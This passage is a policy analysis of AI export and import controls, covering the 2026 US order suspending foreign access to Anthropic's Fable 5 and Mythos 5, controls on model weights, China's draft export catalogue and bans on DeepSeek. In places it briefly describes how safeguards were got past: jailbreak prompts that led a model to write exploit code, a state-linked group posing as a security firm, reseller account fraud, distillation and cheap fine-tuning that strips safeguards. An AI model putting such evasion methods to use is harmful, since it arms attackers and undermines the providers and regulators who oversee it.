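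On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions had been approved, all of them American. In effect, access now depended on identity rather than nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so nobody could use that model for another four days, although it was less dangerous than Mythos 5.

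Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

### What worried the government

Officials never published their reasons for the order. By Anthropic's account, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards (known as jailbreaking). Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that eight other models also completed the exploit task when it tested them, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If so, the order did not keep this capability from foreign attackers, who could get it from a Chinese company. However,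 Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it was defending its main product shortly before a planned stock market listing.

Other accounts point to concerns about China. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with it. Semafor reported that US officials thought some of the model's partners were too close to China, apparently referring to a South Korean telecommunications company.

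Neither concern requires denying access to all foreign users. Better filters could address jailbreaks, and a shorter list of partners could exclude untrustworthy ones.

Hoefer distinguishes two standards a government might use. The narrower one restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do, while the broader one restricts any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. The argument for the broader standard is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. That argument is strong for published weights but weaker for a hosted model, which the provider can still switch off. The narrower standard is therefore the better default for denying hosted access, although it requires the regulator to know what rival models can do, including those anyone can download.

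The dispute ended with a control on how the model is used. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

### Whether answering a request is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS inform a company by letter that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. BIS often sends such letters to chip companies about particular buyers, but Just Security describes the breadth of this letter as unprecedented.

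Both powers require an export, re-export or transfer. When someone in Canada puts a question to a hosted model, only an answer crosses the border. BIS had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that suggested this is not an export, and all three were still on its website in June. The 2009 opinion concerned rented computing power. BIS (2014) is closer to the case of hosted models. It concluded that a provider does not export a program to customers who use it in the cloud without downloading it, as the lawyer Thomas DeButts explains. Meanwhile, supporters of the Remote Access Security Act were asking Congress to give BIS a power that the letter already relied on.

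The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a way around the opinions. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the provider has clearly sent the answer to the user. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objects that Lutnick restricted whole models rather than particular answers, and never identified the controlled items that the answers would help to make. The objection seems right for the June order, but Rozenshtein's theory could support a narrower order, such as one against answers that contain working attack code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considered the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear.

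On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault first.

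No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and it called the harm from losing access "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute and interfered with its contractual right to use Fable 5. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

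### Allies without access

The order cut off governments that were helping to make the models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and it was evaluating the new models when it lost access to them. After weeks of negotiation, the European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June, but lost it within days. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

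At the G7 summit in mid-June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between countries inside and outside it. It also argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone needs in a crisis.

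That second point matters more for the running rule. A coalition whose members accept one another's test results needs testers in several countries with access to the same models. If one member can suddenly withdraw that access, the others will hesitate to rely on it.

OpenAI's customers faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the US government's request, the company released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step. There were no published criteria for joining the group, so foreign companies outside it could do little but wait.

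### How a denial weakens

The users a government most wants to exclude are also the most motivated to get around a block. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, even though the company did not support access from China. The group got past the location rule and hid the purpose of its requests by posing as a security firm doing defensive work.

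Resellers let less skilled people evade the restrictions too. They open accounts in permitted countries and sell access to customers elsewhere, so the provider sees only the reseller. In February 2026 Anthropic said one such network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Some of these customers want to copy the model rather than use it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer does not get the original weights and still needs chips and a reasonable model to start from, but it avoids much of the work of producing good training data.

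Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of gathering over 16 million exchanges in this way through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might produce, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic made these counts itself while it was arguing for tighter chip controls. They do not measure how much the exchanges improved the three developers' models.

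Providers can make copying less rewarding. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reports that Fable 5 sends some requests that look like distillation to the older Opus 4.8, so the copier learns from a weaker model. Some copying needs no account, because people post models' answers online. DeepSeek has acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models.

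Under the running rule, a distilled copy is a new and untested model, and it may not have the original's safeguards. If its developer publishes the weights, denying access to the hosted model no longer stops anyone who can use them. Denying hosted access therefore only delays foreign users at best, and it delays ordinary criminals longer than it delays a well-funded foreign laboratory.

### What a workable order would contain

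A better order would restrict a capability instead of a named product. The regulator might define that capability as the ability to write working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, then test whether foreign users can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they require, and how easily others can find them. These criteria are sensible if someone other than the developer does the scoring. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the resulting threshold in a control-list category reserved for new technologies, so that every developer would know what triggers a restriction.

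The order also has to define the users it covers by something a provider can check. It could bar organisations with headquarters or majority owners in listed countries, and require proof of identity from anyone else who wants the restricted capability. If 20,000 of 100 million users ask for it, the provider has to check only those 20,000, and the rest can keep using the model for ordinary tasks such as drafting letters and debugging code.

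Giving notice is harder because it prompts attackers to hurry. The government could act in two stages. On the first day, the provider would send everyone's requests for the restricted capability to an older model. It would then have perhaps 14 days to build its identity checks and readmit legitimate users. In June, security researchers would have lost a useful tool for two weeks, but Legion's Canadian developers could have kept working.

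From the beginning, licence exceptions should cover the developer's own staff, the safety institutes of participating countries, and organisations abroad that defend hospitals, banks or power grids. The criteria for adding other users should be public, and each decision should have a deadline, so that a Korean telecommunications company, for example, would learn within weeks whether it qualified and what it would have to change if it did not.

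Finally, the company needs written reasons, in a classified annex if necessary, and a quick appeal to someone outside the department that issued the order. Ordinary litigation is too slow. The June order lasted 18 days, and Legion's lawsuit was a week old when the order ended. An independent reviewer could hear customers as well as the developer and rule within ten days. The order could also expire after 60 days unless the government produced fresh evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 19 June that he did not see Anthropic as a security threat. The order stayed in force for another eleven days, when a reviewer could have asked the Commerce Department why it was still needed.

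## Export controls on model weights

Restrictions on hosted access work only if the weights stay on servers that the provider controls. A government can use export controls to keep them there, but weights are much harder to control than chips because a model can be copied for almost nothing, while a smuggler has to physically move every chip. A model with two trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, is a 2-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and an office connection of one gigabit per second can send it abroad in about four and a half hours.

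Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model offline, without an account that someone else could close. Holding a model of that size in memory takes about 25 H100s, so few people could run it at home. Users can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, weakened a model's safeguards.

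*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that publishing the weights also removes the chance to correct a mistake. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that testers have missed a dangerous capability that would cause 10 units of harm a month. If the provider of a hosted model discovers the problem and switches the model off after one month, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5 units. If the weights are public and defenders need 24 months to adapt, it is 0.05 × 10 × 24 = 12 units. The same test result might therefore justify hosting a model but not publishing it.

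The running rule should therefore set a stricter standard for published weights, and testers should try the model with its safeguards removed. The rule could also require developers to host a model for several months before publishing its weights, so that dangers the tests missed have time to appear.

### Private, placed abroad or published

If a developer holds its weights privately, an export control works much as it does for other technology. Sending the file to a foreign subsidiary or buyer is plainly an export, but it is unclear whether answering a foreign user's request legally counts as one. The government can identify the recipient and refuse the licence. A licence requirement does not stop theft, so the developer also needs good security.

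Weights in a foreign data centre are more exposed. The developer may still operate the model and be able to delete it, but local staff might copy the file, or a local court might order that it be handed over. A government could license transfers to such data centres on condition that they limit outgoing traffic. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to extract a 2-terabyte file.

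When a developer publishes weights for everyone, there is no particular recipient to check, so the government's only real choice is whether to allow publication. Just Security points out that customer checks would destroy the open access that defines open-weight models, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse.

### The first American attempt

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also rationed chips, created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning, and required a licence to export their weights to any destination. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), BIS would presume refusal for all but a list of favoured countries, and would presume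 it for those too if the recipient or its parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

The control also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US export law. A company that rented out computing power was supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export the finished model, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025).

Category 4E091 had three important exclusions:

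- It did not cover published weights.
- It did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most heavily trained published model.
- A developer could build a closed model on published weights if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher.

The second exclusion loosened the control whenever someone published a model trained with more operations than any earlier published model. If a Chinese developer had published one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported any closed model below that level without a 4E091 licence. This makes sense if operations measure capability well. But a more efficient developer might have published an equally capable model trained with a tenth of the operations, and the exclusion's limit would not have risen.

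The first exclusion let an American developer publish its weights for the whole world without a licence. Sending the same weights only to one hospital outside the favoured countries still required a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

When BIS wrote the criteria for Category 4E091, it did not believe that any existing model met them, and it never enforced the rule. The National Law Review reports that the remote-access rule of November 2026 formally rescinded the whole AI Diffusion Rule. Category 4E091 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a control on model weights can work.

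### The authority that remains

The US government can still restrict weights under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that end-user and end-use controls apply even to US-made items that BIS has not listed. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that foreign companies could still be added to the Entity List for training models for Chinese companies if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS can also send individual letters like the one Anthropic received.

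Before BIS lists an emerging technology, the Act requires the government to consider whether foreigners are developing it too, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail this test, and she thinks this is why agencies have imposed so few. Her argument is strongest for models with close foreign equivalents and weaker for a model with a capability that nobody abroad has matched.

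To order a developer not to publish its model weights, BIS would also have to narrow the exclusion for published technology in its own regulations. The developer would probably argue in court that the order violated its freedom of speech.

### China's October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of the 23 additions that concern AI, six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

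According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China's export prohibitions cover technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, high-performance agents for sensitive government and defence settings, certain systems for verifying whether content is genuine, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category of data.

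The licensing entries include AI tools for finding software flaws, technology for coordinating agents, chip designs, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation technology for Chinese and ethnic minority languages. Models trained on "important data" would also need a licence. A model would be exempt if that data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several security conditions, or if the data is lawfully available to the public.

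A separate entry covers the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

According to ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold as of 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The draft lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency as possible measures for the ranking threshold, but does not specify which organisation's ranking counts.

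For a model that would need a licence, the company's obligations depend on how it supplies the model:

| How the company supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an API, website or app | Outside the control |
| A foreign customer receives the weights | Licence, even if the company keeps the intellectual property |
| The company puts the weights on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
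| A lightweight version runs on the customer's device | Outside the control, though "lightweight" has no detailed definition |
| The company publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the control |

The ministry told journalists that automatic licences should mostly allow companies to export as soon as they file (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). It also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

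The catalogue was still a draft, but a duty to register exports took effect immediately. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. ChinaTalk notes that the rule on foreign control would have covered Meta's purchase of Manus. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may include publishing model weights.

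Registration did not stop Chinese companies from publishing. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system worked, and well-known companies may get faster treatment than small ones. The consultation closed on 15 November. Akin still described the catalogue as a proposal five days later, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

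China would thus have much of the system the running rule needs, because a ministry would hear about a frontier model before its weights left the country. But an automatic licence does not require the developer to show that the model cannot help someone make a pathogen. China could add that requirement later, or replace automatic approval with individual review, without building a new system.

### Countries that build on Chinese weights

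The draft would not take away models that people have already downloaded. An Indian bank that runs a Qwen model on its own servers could keep using it, but might have to wait for the next version. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes the analyst Alex Colville, who warned that compliance could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. Colville also thought it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

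The draft will soon cover more models. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, so two trillion may soon be an ordinary size.

If Beijing began refusing licences, foreign users could still use the newest models through Chinese APIs. But a hospital in Jakarta, for example, would have to send its data to the provider, which could raise the price or close the account. The controls would therefore make countries more dependent on China. The ministry could also use licences to reward diplomatic support. It promised easier terms for some exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025.

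Most governments cannot easily train a replacement model. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI uses. Governments could save copies of current weights and pay local developers to maintain them, but those models would fall further behind each year. Countries could also share the cost of a new open model. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, whose members include the French company Mistral AI and the Indian company Sarvam, is one commercial attempt at this, though Nvidia gains from any model that increases demand for its chips.

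### Acting before publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still limit these risks, but only at "the right chokepoints". For the running rule, the most useful chokepoint is the first transfer abroad. A developer whose model fails the biological test at home could send the weights to a subsidiary in Singapore, which could then publish them. An export control lets the government stop that transfer, while the running rule alone might apply only after the release, to a company outside the government's reach.

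Export controls on model weights work if the weights originate in the participating country. If a laboratory in Shenzhen trains and publishes a model, the participating country has no export to block. Under category 4E091, the United States claimed authority over foreign weights trained on American-controlled chips, but it excluded published models. A new rule could include them. However, a laboratory with no business in the United States could ignore that rule, so the useful point of control would be the supply of chips before training.

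Controls can also interfere with safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. A control on weights might make a developer wait for a licence before British experts could examine its model, so the rules should exempt transfers to approved foreign testers.

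### Whether restriction reduces safety

Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves risky activity to places where nobody can monitor it, as people turn to unauthorised tools, foreign clouds and less regulated providers. He cites chip smuggling and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

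The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion increases total harm. Total harm would increase only if leakage multiplied by the returning share of harm exceeded 1. The survey also concerned employers' bans on public AI tools, and employees' use of a banned chatbot to write emails is weak evidence of what happens when a government stops the publication of a dangerous model.

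The objection applies much more to a broad control than to the running rule. Suppose developers in participating countries plan to publish 20 frontier models in a year and two fail the tests. A ban above a computing threshold might stop all 20, and their users would look elsewhere. The running rule would stop only the two that failed, so most users could choose from the other 18. People who wanted the two failed models for their dangerous abilities would still search abroad, and if a foreign developer published an equivalent, the rule would only have delayed them.

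Gomes also notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service. The experiment he cites did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model that is now several generations old. But a provider can inspect the training examples and close the account, whereas nobody supervises fine-tuning on a private computer. The experiment is therefore a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services, but it does little to justify treating hosted and published models alike.

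His own solution is to build controls into chips so that others can verify what software the chips run, with an international body overseeing the system. He acknowledges that existing chips lack these features, so this will not help a government that has to decide about a release next month. He also discusses subsidised, monitored cloud access, which could start much sooner and would give a university in Nairobi a reason not to look for an untested model.

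American opponents of restrictions also cite competition. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would lead other countries to use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier development. OpenAI sells closed models and would benefit if his view prevailed. The International Center for Law & Economics disputes Ball's claim and wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread.

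Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions when officials considered restricting Chinese open models in 2026. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should have to meet requirements to reduce their risks. The running rule follows that approach, but if a model's basic abilities make it dangerous, the requirement may amount to a ban on publishing it.

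### Choosing a threshold

A government cannot test every model, so it needs a way to decide which developers must apply for a licence. The four main types of threshold fail in different ways:

| Threshold | What it catches | How it ages | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Expensive models, before training ends | Better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations | Copy a stronger model's answers, build on published weights or under-report |
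| Number of parameters | Large models, including those that use only a few parameters at a time | Large models become ordinary, and small ones improve | Design a model just below the limit |
| Ranking | Leading or popular models, whatever their design | It moves with the market, but ten models always qualify | Withhold the model from tests, or wait for rivals to push it down the list |
| Measured capability | Models with the dangerous ability itself | Tests need replacing as models and attack methods change | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to hide the ability |

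Computing power and size can give opposite answers about the same model. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network is active for each word fragment. A common approximation puts training at six operations per active parameter per fragment. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, would need

6 × 95 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

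to train on 30 trillion fragments. It exceeds China's size threshold but uses only about a sixth of the operations in its computing threshold. If all the parameters were active, training would take about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations and the model would exceed both.

China's ranking threshold has other odd effects. A single ranking organisation could bring up to 50 models under the control, since there are ten places on each of the five named measures, and other organisations could add more. A weaker model might need a licence because it is cheap and popular. A developer could also bring its model under the control by making it safer, because safety is one of the measures.

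Measured capability is closest to the purpose of the running rule, but it is a poor first filter because finding out whether the law applies would require expensive tests. A legislator could require developers to notify the regulator if a model exceeds a low limit on either computation or size, perhaps 10²⁵ operations or one trillion parameters. The regulator should also be able to call in smaller models, including fine-tuned and copied ones, when there is evidence of a dangerous ability. Only the test result would then decide whether the developer may publish or export the weights, regardless of the model's size.

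## Restricting foreign AI at the border and in the home market

A country's export controls do not apply to a model that a laboratory abroad trains and publishes, so a country that wants to keep the model out has to restrict imports. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they can do little about most foreign AI, which arrives as a download or as answers from a server abroad. An import restriction therefore has to place legal obligations on people and companies at home who buy, sell, host or pass on the model.

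### Six places to put the duty

| Step | Who has to act | How a government enforces it | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Public agencies and their suppliers | Contract terms, blocks on office networks, loss of future contracts | Staff use their own phones, or a supplier does not know which model its product contains |
| Rules for regulated businesses | Banks, hospitals, power companies | Inspectors and licences that already exist | The business buys the same function from an unregulated vendor |
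| Rules for goods with AI inside | Makers and importers of cars, phones and machines | Declarations before sale, and customs checks on the goods | The maker adds the model later in a software update |
| Rules for app stores and payment services | A few large companies | Fines | People use the website, a free service or a foreign card |
| Rules for cloud providers and sites that host weights | Companies that run or distribute models | Takedown orders, fines, audits of what they host | People rename the file or share it directly |
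| General prohibition | Everyone | Internet blocks, searches, criminal penalties | Virtual private networks and private copies |

Restrictions further down the table are broader and harder to enforce. A government can usually ban purchases by its own agencies without a new law, since it is only choosing what to buy. Under the running rule, such a ban would keep an untested model out of the tax office but leave it on sale to everyone else. A general prohibition would cover everyone, but inspectors would have to search private computers to enforce it.

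The United States already regulates some goods that contain foreign software. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars the sale of internet-connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with model year 2027, and requires manufacturers to declare that they comply.

App stores are easy to regulate because Apple and Google run most of the market outside China. Under a 2024 US law against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, app stores and hosting companies faced fines of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to reach the app. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores in January 2025, though existing users could keep it. They restored it the next month, after the Justice Department assured them they would face no penalties. Restricting payment services is a weaker control because it can only stop models that people pay for.

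The law also has to define these companies by what they do, or a regulator may have no power over the company it needs to regulate. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)*, describes how the chatbot Grok produced sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, concluded that it had no jurisdiction over Grok's developer, xAI, because the chatbot is not a service that lets users share content with one another.

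### The American order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app on Apple's US store in January 2025. The Pentagon blocked it within a day and NASA within the week, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025), and several states barred it from official devices. A ban across the civilian government came eighteen months later, when the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, signed it on 24 July 2026. The Federal Register published it on 20 October.

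Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which an interagency council studies a supplier and recommends action. The Homeland Security secretary can then issue an order for civilian agencies, while the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own systems. The supplier has 30 days to answer the recommendation and can appeal to a federal court within 60 days of learning of the order, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains.

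The order bars civilian agencies from buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the parallel defence and intelligence orders are narrower.

Many civilian contracts also require contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or any subcontractor have supplied or used such products in their government work, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A contractor that finds one has three business days to report it. For example, if a company runs a call centre for the Agriculture Department and its subcontractor translates letters with a tool built on DeepSeek's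 weights, the company has to find the tool, report it and stop using it on that contract. The subcontractor can still sell the tool to private customers such as supermarkets.

ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the order's signing to request exceptions. That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register, so a contractor that first read of it there was too late to ask its agency for an exception.

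The department's reasons fit some of these products better than others. It objected mainly that DeepSeek stores users' data and prompts in China, where the authorities can demand them. That is a good reason to block DeepSeek's own app, but running a copy of the weights on an American server sends nothing to China. The department also warned that the models themselves may contain malware. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department cited research that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but flaws in the app are little evidence about the weights.

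The order also names only one developer, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen and still comply. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that the same officials have worried about Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

### Five other governments

| Country | First action | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | The app was still missing from Italian stores a year later, but the service stayed in use |
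| South Korea | February 2025 | Data protection law, and ministries' own security decisions | DeepSeek suspended downloads, changed its practices and returned in April |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Information-security rules for public bodies | Agencies had to stop using it, but private use stayed legal |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | A binding direction under the government's protective security policy | Federal agencies had to remove it, but private use stayed legal |
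| Germany | 27 June 2025 | EU data protection law, through the complaint procedure of the Digital Services Act | Apple and Google had to examine the complaint, but no order required them to remove the app |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted fastest. It sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to EU law. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that officials then opened the website, found that existing users could still log in, and concluded that DeepSeek was offering the service in Italy. They ordered it to immediately stop processing Italians' data. The violations they listed included storing data in China without the required safeguards and failing to appoint a representative in the EU.

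Italy's competition authority, meanwhile, objected that DeepSeek had not properly warned Italians that its chatbot could make things up. It negotiated with the company and closed the case in December 2025 after DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek e allucinazioni* found one already on the login page. The competition authority agreed to these warnings almost a year after another Italian authority had told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data.

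South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and rewrote its privacy policy, and the app became available again. DeepSeek had something to gain by complying, since the regulator had told it what to change. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the foreign, trade and defence ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their own computers.

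There seem to be no reliable counts of DeepSeek's users before and after any of these bans. The best measurements still come from Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT, which some users quickly got around.

Privacy law lets a regulator act within days, but it is a poor basis for a long-term rule. It applies to services that collect personal data. If someone downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them at home, DeepSeek collects no data, but the model may still help them design a pathogen. Courts may also disagree with the regulator about its powers. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and Sun reports that an appeal court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. A country that wants to exclude untested models should pass a law that requires testing.

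### American powers over private buyers

The US government can also restrict foreign technology in private hands. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology from countries that it classes as foreign adversaries, including China. In 2024 the department used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States, though customers could legally keep using it.

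A similar order could stop an American company from paying for a Chinese hosted model. Free model weights would be harder to ban, because the 1977 emergency-powers statute behind the executive order exempts imports of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked an earlier ban on TikTok. Published weights are arguably informational materials too, so Congress would be wise to clarify whether the exemption covers them before anyone tries to enforce a ban.

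A bipartisan House bill of February 2025 would have banned DeepSeek only on government devices, but a bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have prohibited all import or use of Chinese AI. Both bills lapse if they have not passed by January 2027.

The executive branch has been more cautious with China. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that officials had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, but the administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. The administration later chose the procurement ban, the mildest step in the table, and China's commerce ministry still called it discriminatory.

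The United States can also use its supply-chain powers against domestic companies and companies from countries that are not adversaries. The first order under the 2018 Act, issued in 2025, excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence agencies' systems. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the American company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Allied governments should consider both cases before depending on American rules about "trusted" suppliers.

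### China's approval rule and its chip purchases

On paper, China applies the same content and security rules to any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public, wherever it is based. The rules took effect in August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and a filing. If a foreign service does not comply, the internet regulator can have Chinese network operators block it. The rules do not cover companies that use a foreign model only internally.

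A 2024 technical standard extended the filing requirement to products built on other companies' models by limiting providers to models that had completed the filing. The rule also affects foreign companies that sell devices in China. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's models in Chinese iPhones, although Apple offered ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere.

It is hard to tell how much the rule itself keeps out, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in mainland China anyway. But China's system shows that a large country can make approval a condition of access to its market and apply it to goods as well as websites. It also shows the risk that a government will use the approval process to block other things it dislikes, such as political criticism.

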